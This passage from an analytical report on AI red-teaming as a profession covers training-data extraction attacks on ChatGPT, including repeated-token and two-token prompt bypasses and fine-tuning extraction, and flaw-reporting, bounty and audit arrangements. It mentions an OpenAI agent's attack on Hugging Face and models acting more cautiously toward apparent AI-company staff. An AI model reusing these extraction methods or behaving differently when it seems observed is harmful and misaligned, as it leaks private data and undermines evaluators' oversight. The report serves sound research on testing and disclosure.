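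To prove the copying, the team assembled nine terabytes of text from public training collections and searched it for the model's output, counting only matches of at least 50 tokens in a row. About $200 worth of queries produced more than 10,000 such passages. Of the copied passages the team checked for personal details, nearly a tenth contained what looked like a phone number or email address.

The team sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August and published on 28 November, after the 90 days that security researchers usually allow. They also sent drafts to the makers of several open models they had studied. By publication, OpenAI was blocking prompts that repeated a single token many times.

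An OpenAI customer found the next gap. Dropbox, the file-storage company, builds features on OpenAI's models, and its engineers tested the new filter. They found that repeating a two-token phrase still worked (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024, *Bye Bye Bye*). One such phrase, repeated 2,048 times, made GPT-3.5 reproduce the manual of a programming tool, and another made GPT-4 reproduce the Book of Genesis. Dropbox reported this on 24 January 2024, and five days later OpenAI's filter blocked those prompts too.

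OpenAI's repair was a filter, which a deployer can also build. Dropbox could have blocked repetitive prompts in its own products without anyone's permission, and Breitenbach and Wood advise companies that host their own models to provide such protections themselves. But only OpenAI could protect all its customers at once. Neither company's filter would have removed the copied text from the model's parameters. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the discoverers' account, calls such a filter a patch for the exploit rather than a fix for the vulnerability.

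A second attack depended even more on OpenAI. The researchers paid $3 to train GPT-3.5 on 1,000 examples through the company's customisation service. The model then output training data more readily. Nasr and colleagues thought the attack would be hard to prevent without significant changes to the service, which no customer could make.

The poem attack also worked on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, though much less effectively. The model diverged from the prompt in 44% of 3,750 attempts, but only 0.35% of the text it then produced was copied, from a total of 23 documents. Because the leak was so small, the case is a rather weak example of the poor coordination that Sinha and colleagues describe. But it does show that one developer's filter doesn't protect another developer's customers, even when their models share a weakness.

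### Reporting to several developers at once

CERT/CC has coordinated software repairs since 1988 by passing reports to every affected vendor and agreeing a publication date. AI developers have no equally settled arrangement. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same vulnerability. Many AI researchers didn't know that the reporting systems existed. Developers complained that most forms asked only for the model's name, when they also needed its version and whether the tester had reached it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product.

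FLARE-AI, which went online as a demonstration in July 2026, is a single form meant to replace a dozen others. It has about 30 fields, six of them required, and the first questions are whether the flaw has already hurt anyone and whether someone malicious could use it. The tester receives a machine-readable report and chooses which developers, databases and coordinators should get it. The form doesn't accept sexual images of children, which may be illegal even to possess, and directs people to the proper authorities instead.

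One place to send a report is VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate software repairs. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, specialists then review the report, look for the same weakness in other companies' products and, if they think it warranted, arrange disclosure with everyone affected. They can also issue CVE identifiers and public notes.

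This could help most when a flaw spreads from one model into many applications, because the person who found it seldom knows everyone affected. It would also give someone other than the developer a record of the report. But CERT/CC can't change a model's parameters or make a developer do so. With software, it puts pressure on developers mainly through the prospect of publication, but that threat is weak when the details would help somebody build a weapon. CERT/CC says it isn't always clear what "fixing" a vulnerability would mean for AI.

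The scheme is also at an early stage. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) say in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that the demonstration delivers reports to only a few organisations. Longpre and colleagues have yet to measure whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. Leading developers have a separate agreement to share information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to reveal how much its members use the agreement.

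### How many clients a tester can have

A company's reason to pay for a test depends on what it could do with the results. The supplier would learn a good deal from a test of its own assistant, because it chose the assistant's instructions, data and powers and can change them all. Another company's assistant might use the same model with different powers, so it would need a separate test. The market for such tests extends well beyond the 264 companies in Piao and colleagues' sample, and includes businesses the sample excluded because they had only added a chatbot to a website.

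The supplier has less reason to pay for a deep study of the model itself. It could use the results to choose between models or to decide which tasks not to give the assistant, but it couldn't make the most important repairs. Thousands of other customers would need the same study, and each would prefer that someone else pay for it. The developer has the most reason to buy such a study, and few companies develop leading models.

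Software has a similar division. A bank pays for a test of its own network, while Microsoft is the obvious buyer for a new flaw in Windows. But someone looking for flaws in Windows can install a copy and work on it at home, as Jeremy Allison could with Windows NT. Someone testing a closed model works on the developer's servers, under the developer's terms of use.

Those terms often forbid the questions a tester needs to ask. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that promises not to sue researchers may not cover jailbreaks, which many security policies exclude. Piao and colleagues found some promise of legal protection in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that didn't. Access to tools can also be a problem. While Green was experimenting, OpenAI's coding tool stopped working until he sent photographs of his driving licence. Later, OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools refused to help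 him look for confidential instructions, and he switched to Kimi, a Chinese model.

### Testing a company that controls the access

OpenAI and Anthropic pay outsiders for jailbreaks that produce advice on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, a tester must first be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the company then grades the finding against criteria the tester hasn't seen. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already repaired. It is unclear whether a tester may warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness.

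Testers outside these programmes may get no answer. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed the company now called SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that its model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. The only reply was automated. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many leading developers before release. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that even these developers listen but dispute how serious the findings are, and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

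Both men test models, so they would benefit from the reforms they recommend, and the developers might describe these episodes differently. The two men accept that companies need some secrecy, but they object that the agreements last indefinitely and cover far more than the dangerous details.

Anthropic offers looser terms in its programme for jailbreaks that draw help with cyberattacks from Fable 5. It requires no non-disclosure agreement. Testers may warn other developers and may publish at a time agreed with Anthropic, but they are not paid. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure, because the US government had reportedly forced Anthropic to suspend access to the model days after its launch. If they are right, government pressure can help AI testers in some of the ways that embarrassing publicity helped the hackers who criticised Microsoft.

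Penetration testers aren't fully independent either, since the organisation they test usually pays them, but they have more clients. If one client leaves over a harsh report, a firm with 50 clients of equal size loses 2% of its income, while a firm that works for four AI developers of equal size loses 25%. A tester hired by a bank can also criticise Microsoft freely, because Microsoft isn't paying. A tester hired by a developer to examine its model has to criticise the company that pays them, controls their access to the model and may decide what the public hears.

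Other sources of money and access could weaken this dependence. Governments can commission tests, and anyone can test an open-weight model without permission. A large deployer can employ its own testers, as Dropbox did, and may have enough influence as a customer to get a model repaired quickly. A supplier to the laboratory probably wouldn't have that influence.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would receive jailbreak reports all year, grade them by a published standard, tell every affected developer, and let testers publish after a limited delay. Developers would still fund the rewards but would no longer grade reports about their own models.

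### Measuring the dependence

Nobody has good figures on who makes the repairs. Researchers could collect them by following several hundred confirmed failures from first report to last change, noting who received each report, who made the change that reduced the harm and how long it took. They would need to count harmful actions separately from harmful text. If deployers stopped most of the harmful actions without the developer's help, testers of applications would have about as many useful clients as penetration testers do. If most failures reported to deployers remained unfixed until a developer retrained the model, testers would depend on developers more than NVIDIA's argument implies.

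An outside panel could regrade a sample of reports without knowing the developer's grades. If the panel consistently gave higher grades, that would support the charge that companies play down failures in their own models. If the panel mostly agreed with the developer, that would suggest that testers' complaints come more from disappointment than from bias in the developer's grading.

The money would be easier to trace, because testing firms could disclose what share of their income comes from companies whose models they test, and what share comes from the largest of them. They could also record whether they kept their access to a model after publishing findings its developer didn't welcome. A firm that lost a developer's business over such findings and replaced it within a year would be about as independent as an ordinary security consultancy.

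## What kind of profession the differences predict

Thousands of organisations could act on a security tester's report, and anyone could check it by repeating the attack. AI red-teamers can't count on either. They often report a failure rate instead of a single proof, and the flaw often remains after they report it. They also often need outside experts to judge the worst outputs and depend on a few developers for the most fundamental fixes. Several kinds of occupation could grow under these conditions.

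### Five possible outcomes

| Outcome | What favours it | Early signs to look for | Who foresees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specialism within security | Deployers can stop many harmful actions by changing their own software | Security firms sell AI tests, and job advertisements ask for security qualifications | Sinha and colleagues recommend it |
| An independent auditing profession | Developers control access to their models and grade their own results | Laws require outside audits and restrict who may do them | Several governments are planning for it |
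| A scientific evaluation occupation | Measuring a rare failure takes careful experiments | Laboratories and public institutes hire researchers and share methods | Inference, with some support from measurement scientists |
| Panels of domain experts | Only specialists can judge some outputs | Scientists test models for a few days at a time and keep their own jobs | Inference from how developers already work |
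| A largely automated in-house function | Tests need thousands of runs, repeated for every new model | Developers run many more tests without hiring many more testers | Inference; Majumdar and colleagues say only that software could do much of the testing |

Several of these could happen at once. A plan is weaker evidence than a forecast, because a government that drafts a code of ethics for AI auditors wants the profession to exist, whether or not employers will hire them.

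### Security firms that add AI tests

Sinha and colleagues argue for a single field partly because they think extending security's rules, tools and institutions to AI would be easier, faster and cheaper than building new ones. They also expect AI red-teamers to need more security knowledge over time, because products keep adding software around the model. Their case is strongest for failures that a deployer can stop. A security firm that already tests the laboratory supplier's website could test the ordering assistant on the same visit, and the supplier could follow most of its advice without the developer's help.

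Security firms have begun to sell AI testing and assurance. NVISO tests AI products, and Desai (*Schellman CEO*, 2026) heads a cybersecurity assessment firm that now offers AI assurance, the wider work of checking and reporting whether an AI system is trustworthy. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) names the defence contractor Booz Allen among the many companies that evaluate AI systems for clients. The Berkman Klein Center's *An Inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team* quotes Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who worked on that team and considers AI red-teaming and cybersecurity "the same in one important way" because both are a continuous contest with adversaries who adapt. This similarity applies only to failures that involve an attacker.

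Qualifications are less developed. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) mentions certificates of competence in AI assurance but says their quality is hard to judge. No organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service, issued any of them. Security had dozens of competing certifications by 2003. Judging by that history, AI assurance and red-teaming may well go through a similar phase, because a training company can sell a course before anyone agrees what testers need to know.

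Some certificates cover products rather than people. Desai reports that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and a company called AIUC now offer a joint service. An accountant carries out a SOC 2 examination, which covers a company's security controls, and AIUC certifies the company's AI agents after technical tests that it repeats every quarter. Quarterly retesting suits flaws that are never fully fixed, but the arrangement gives a central role to accountants, who are not security testers.

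### Auditors for AI developers

A red-teamer looks for failures that nobody has listed, while an auditor checks a company's claims and practices against a standard. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* defines "frontier AI auditing", the auditing of companies that build the most advanced models, as covering both claims and practices. Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit think tank, in January 2026. Fortune (2026) describes its purpose as stopping AI companies from grading their own homework. The Decoder reported that it had raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies.

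*Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026) discusses moving the focus of audits from individual models to the organisations that build them. This suits a field where test results go out of date with each release. An auditor could check whether a developer retests every model, who reads the results and whether anyone has the power to delay a launch, and those answers might stay true for a year. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, who wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), come from more than two dozen organisations, including METR, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, an underwriting company and the product-testing firm UL Solutions. Interest is therefore broad, but the existence of a think tank that promotes audits is not evidence that anyone is carrying them out.

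New laws, such as California's AB 1405, enacted on 9 September 2026, are better evidence. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a register of AI auditors by January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" audit. A California Assembly analysis of the bill's 2025 version defined a covered audit as one that a state law requires an independent outsider to perform. Under that definition, anyone could still red-team a chatbot for a client who commissioned the work voluntarily. The legislature's summary mentions fees, disclosures and rules on independence, but not an exam.

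The independence rules loosened as the bill advanced. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The enacted version forbids job negotiations only while the auditor is taking part in the audit, and adds a general ban on interests that would reasonably be expected to impair independence.

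CIO Dive describes a companion law, SB 813, on how outside organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* adds that Illinois now requires developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year, and that Virginia has asked a commission to recommend how to license auditors. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst quoted by MLex (2026), predicts that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit".

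The federal arrangement is voluntary. In September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord that included outside assessment of their safety controls. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each has since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for its controls in place by 31 January 2027. The companies will write these standards themselves, and will choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. The auditors have no deadline for completing any work.

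Desai complains that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit or what independence requires, so two developers could keep the same promise with very different amounts of scrutiny. Desai's firm would gain from stricter requirements, but the accord does leave both undefined. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed in November 2026, is even vaguer. It sets no deadlines, and The Next Web reported that it commits signatories to outside testing only "where appropriate".

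Britain has put more thought into the people who would do the work. The UK government considered three ways to raise quality: registering or certifying individuals, certifying their methods, and accrediting their firms. It chose to start with individuals, and suggested auditing as the first specialism because that part of the market is relatively mature. It also thought creating a regulated body straight away might be premature.

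In June 2026 the government convened a consortium, led by BCS, the chartered institute for IT. Its members have a year to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills that different jobs need, and identify the information that assurance firms need from their clients. The work was under way by September, according to techUK's *One year on*. The growth forecasts behind this work are unreliable. The government thinks the market could grow from £1.01 billion in 2024 to £18.8 billion by 2035, nearly nineteen times its size, while a techUK director quoted in the consortium's announcement spoke of sixfold growth over the next decade.

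### Diagnosis without treatment

In Abbott's terms, AI auditors and red-teamers share a weakness, because they diagnose problems that somebody else has to treat. Other occupations have kept control of their work despite this weakness. A pathologist, for example, examines a tissue sample and tells the surgeon whether a tumour is malignant. The pathologist doesn't operate, but the surgeon may need the report to decide how much tissue to remove, and a second pathologist can check the same slide. Pathologists are also doctors, with the same basic training and licence as the people they advise.

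Financial auditors can't correct a company's accounts either. They can still influence an unwilling company, partly because the law requires many companies to publish audited accounts, and partly because investors and lenders may withdraw their money if an auditor refuses to approve the accounts.

The comparison with pathologists is discouraging for AI red-teamers. Most developers can release a model without an outsider's report, automated graders disagree about the same answers, and a tester can't give a colleague access to a closed model for a second opinion without the developer's permission. Financial auditing is a more promising comparison. Illinois has created a legal duty, and The Decoder's account of AVERI mentions that business customers and insurers could apply pressure where no such duty exists. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) states that investors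 already ask for evidence of assurance and that insurers take it into account. An insurer wouldn't have to understand the model to give the developer a reason to act, because it could charge more after a bad audit.

AI red-teaming can also learn from the failures of financial auditing. The Transparency Coalition argues that auditors stake their reputations on each set of accounts, and cites the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after it approved the books of the energy company Enron. But the risk to its reputation did not stop the firm from approving them. Companies usually choose and pay their auditors, as AI developers do with their evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies select. It proposes a clearing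 house to accredit evaluators and provide funding.

An occupation that can't treat the problems it diagnoses can probably still hold a jurisdiction if someone is required to obtain its diagnosis and outsiders trust that another member would reach the same one. This is an inference from the two comparisons, since Abbott wrote decades before anyone tested language models. Legislators have begun to require AI audits, but agreement between auditors has to come from better methods.

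Established occupations may benefit instead of red-teamers, and several have already made claims to AI assurance. California conditionally exempts licensed accountants from some of AB 1405's disclosure and independence rules, and leaves their own board to investigate complaints about them. In Britain, the Chartered Quality Institute's chief executive wants AI assurance to follow established principles of quality management, while BCS hopes for registrations and certifications. Each group describes the job in terms of what its members already know, as Abbott would expect. The UK Cyber Security Council is not a founding member of the consortium, even though the government cited its work as an example.

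If auditors come mostly from accounting and quality management, red-teamers might end up as technicians who supply them with evidence. Desai thinks audits need both technical evaluators to judge how models behave and assurance professionals to judge a company's controls. Whoever signs the report would probably have the higher status.

### Evaluation as a science

The lack of agreement between testers favours a profession whose members mostly do measurement. They would work in laboratories and public institutes, design experiments, repeat one another's tests and publish their methods where that was safe. Career success would depend more on the quality of this research than on passing an exam. This would follow from the statistics of rare failures and the difficulty of grading harm.

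There are early signs of such a profession in Britain. The National Physical Laboratory, which maintains the country's measurement standards, is setting up a Centre for AI Measurement. Its chief executive told BCS that claims about AI safety need tests that are consistent, independent and able to withstand scrutiny. The UK's AI Security Institute has worked with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined on secure enclaves, protected computing environments in which outsiders can evaluate a model. The government has set aside £11 million for new methods of AI assurance, about 1% of the AI assurance market's estimated value in 2024.

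The need for such work is fairly clear. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls effective assessment an open technical challenge, because evaluations often fail to measure what their designers intended. Eric Syphard, Booz Allen's head of AI, told Curi that many evaluations leave out how much a model's answers vary. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* found no standard for a rigorous AI audit.

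Staffing could be a serious obstacle. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert to match every role in the development team. That would restrict the work to very large institutes. The rule is probably too strict for most tests, since the laboratory supplier's tester could find the alarming scenes without knowing how the developer runs its data centres. But an auditor who has to verify a developer's account of its training would need to understand much of what the developer's staff do.

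Training is another gap. A contributor to an article by ICAEW, the accountants' institute for England and Wales, said in September 2025 that "there's no university course for this". In the same article, a BCS policy specialist said AI assurance workers should have a basic grasp of statistics, among other things. If universities filled the gap, evaluation scientists would have a course of study and probably a period of supervised research, two of the six mechanisms that usually go with professional status. Like most scientists, they might never have a licence.

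### Experts who stay in their own professions

Virologists and chemists who judge model outputs already have professions, so they may have little reason to join another. Sinha and colleagues recommend that security teams consult such experts, but don't predict that expert panels will become the main way of testing models.

The evidence for panels comes mostly from developers. Anthropic and OpenAI bring in scientists for particular exercises, who then return to their usual work. Research by the Alan Turing Institute for the UK government's roadmap found that every kind of AI auditor needs some specialist knowledge of the relevant sector. Majumdar and colleagues cite evidence that most company employees who red-team AI have limited knowledge of law, ethics, history or other languages and cultures. A permanent team could hardly cover all those subjects, which is a good reason to hire people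 as needed.

But a panel doesn't maintain anything between meetings, so somebody else has to keep the old attacks, run the tests on each new model, notice odd results and decide which expert to call. The panels are therefore more likely to support one of the other occupations than to replace it. They could still become more formal. For instance, a public body might keep a list of vetted virologists, so that a tester at a small company could find one and a developer couldn't choose only those it expected to be lenient.

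### How much of the work software can do

OpenAI has trained a model to attack its other models, and developers already use automated graders for most answers. Majumdar and colleagues argue that software could do a large share of what companies call AI red-teaming, because it is structured testing. If they are right, employers may need fewer testers than the amount of testing suggests, and most of those testers could be the developers' own staff. The White House accord also encourages in-house work by requiring signatories to form internal teams to monitor model safety by the same date they must hire auditors.

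Automation is also changing security. In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who works on several open-source projects, told a security mailing list that the projects faced "a seemingly unending deluge of vulnerability reports" from researchers using language models. Maintainers were also using models to write fixes and public advisories. Stanley was tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw a model had found, and to stop keeping such reports private while a project prepared its fix.

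Dahlman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, replied that it depends on how much the search costs. If a small model on a home computer can find a flaw, attackers will probably find it too. A flaw that took a company tens of thousands of dollars of computing to find may stay hidden longer. Dahlman also argued that models speed up finding flaws more than fixing them, so publishing everything at once would only interrupt maintainers more often. One exchange on a mailing list can't show how common the problem is. But in 2026 the PHP team was closing far more reports than it turned into CVE identifiers, whatever tools the senders had used. Sorting reports is clearly a large job even for an organised project.

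When software makes flaws easy to find, testers earn less from finding ordinary ones, and knowing which reports matter becomes more valuable. In Abbott's terms, the work moves from diagnosis towards inference. Security teams have some practice with this, since they already use tools to clear away the easy flaws before people look for the harder ones.

Automation could strengthen in-house teams more in AI red-teaming than it has in open-source security, because of who owns the tools and the model. In open-source projects, outsiders produce the reports and maintainers have to sort them. The developer of a closed model can produce the attacks itself, run them on a version without safeguards and keep the results private. An outside tester with the same attack software would have to pay for access and might lose the account.

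Developers still have reasons to use human testers, including some from outside the company. Automated graders are least reliable on unusual subjects, and the failures that matter most may be ones nobody has written a test for. Krywko also describes an August 2026 experiment by Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, that gave models identical tasks but varied the identity of the person asking. The models tended to be more cautious with people who appeared to work for AI companies. The effects were small on average, but they are a reason to doubt tests run only by a developer's staff.

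### The National Research Council's criteria

The National Research Council's committee did not treat cybersecurity as a single occupation, and it would probably not have treated AI red-teaming as one either. But it also advised against professionalising every individual role. The table therefore applies the committee's criteria separately to testing AI applications, such as the ordering assistant, and to testing whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as knowledge that would help someone make a weapon. The ratings are inferences from the evidence in 2025 and 2026.

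| Criterion | Testing applications | Testing dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Stable knowledge and skills | Partly met: security's basics last, but particular attacks date quickly | Partly met: statistics and biology last, but nobody has agreed a standard for the tests |
| Stable roles and boundaries | Partly met where security firms do the work | Not met: auditors, scientists and developers' staff all do some of it |
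| Career ladder tied to credentials | Partly met: testers can borrow security's titles | Not met |
| Agreed ethical standards | Partly met: security's codes and rules of engagement cover break-ins | Not met: individual agreements decide what a tester may publish |
| Evidence that workers lack skills | Moderate | Moderate |
| Doubts about practitioners' legitimacy | Few | Serious |
| Concerns about accountability | Moderate | Serious |
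| A mechanism that would remedy the problem | An exam could help buyers choose a tester | Rules on independence and access would help more than an exam |
| Benefits greater than costs | Possible for voluntary certification | Doubtful for a licence at present |

Most of the evidence of missing skills comes from the industry. techUK describes a shortage of people who combine technical, legal, ethical and sector knowledge, and points out that AI assurance has no agreed list of competencies, no clear career path and no professional body of its own. The Alan Turing Institute found that firms train auditors in-house because outside courses are expensive and rarely practical. These findings are plausible, but BCS, which leads the consortium, also sells certifications, so the committee would have been right to ask for evidence from a source that doesn't sell them.

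Most doubts about legitimacy concern the small number of organisations that test the leading models. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to the largest companies. METR investigated an attack on Hugging Face by an OpenAI agent, and one of the lead investigators is married to an AI safety specialist who later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR doesn't accept money from the leading developers, and a spokesperson said the board appointment came after the investigation ended. People in the field reply that it has always been small, and that former employees of developers are well suited to judging models.

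Disclosing personal and financial ties might help settle that argument, as might a longer gap between working for a developer and auditing it, which California considered and dropped. An exam wouldn't settle it, because nobody is accusing METR's staff of incompetence. An exam also can't make a developer hand over information, so the UK government's plan to specify what assurance firms need from their clients would help capability testers more than a new qualification would.

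The audits that Illinois requires partly resemble the committee's one clear case for professionalisation, digital forensics for the courts. In both, the law defines when the work is needed, and somebody has to rely on the result. But a forensic examiner's expertise was narrow and the accepted techniques were fairly settled, whereas an AI auditor may have to judge cybersecurity, biology and company management in a single report. Requiring a licence now could also drive away self-taught people, and according to ICAEW, AI assurance workers are mostly teaching themselves.

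### A split between applications and capabilities

Based on the table, application testing could become part of security, and capability testing could become a branch of evaluation science. This is also an inference, although CSET came close to it in concluding that prompt-based testing and cyber red-teaming need different expertise.

Application testers and capability testers have different customers as well as different skills. Any business that builds on a model might buy an application test, but only a few developers, governments and perhaps insurers have a reason to pay for a study of dangerous capabilities. An application tester can usually recommend a change to the product and check it on the next visit, whereas a capability tester estimates a danger that may remain whatever the client does. Capability testers also have to keep their best findings secret, so they would need vetting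 that most application testers would not.

Some work doesn't fit neatly into either security testing or measurement. Developers who test whether a model can break into computers are measuring a dangerous capability, but security testers are the domain experts. Prompt injection is an application problem for the supplier and a measurement problem for the developer, which wants to know whether each new model resists it better. Microsoft's red team already looks for both security flaws and harmful outputs, and a large company may find one mixed team more convenient than two separate ones.

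Job advertisements would give an early indication of whether the profession is splitting. If it is, advertisements for application testers should increasingly list penetration-testing experience, while those for capability testers list research degrees, statistics or laboratory work. Researchers could also follow individual testers for several years to see whether they move between the two kinds of job. Frequent moves would suggest one occupation with two specialisms, while a lasting wage gap without such moves would suggest two occupations.

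Ordinary failures that involve neither a break-in nor a weapon are the hardest to assign to a profession. A chatbot may give a patient the wrong dose, encourage someone in distress or rank women's job applications below men's. These failures may harm more people than a rare jailbreak, yet security firms have little experience with them, and institutes that study catastrophic risks have other priorities. Some of the testing could go to people who already regulate the activity, such as medical device assessors or employment lawyers, with help from someone who knows how to test a model. Content moderators might also take on more of it. If neither happens, a company could pass a security test and an outside audit without anyone checking the advice that most of its customers read.
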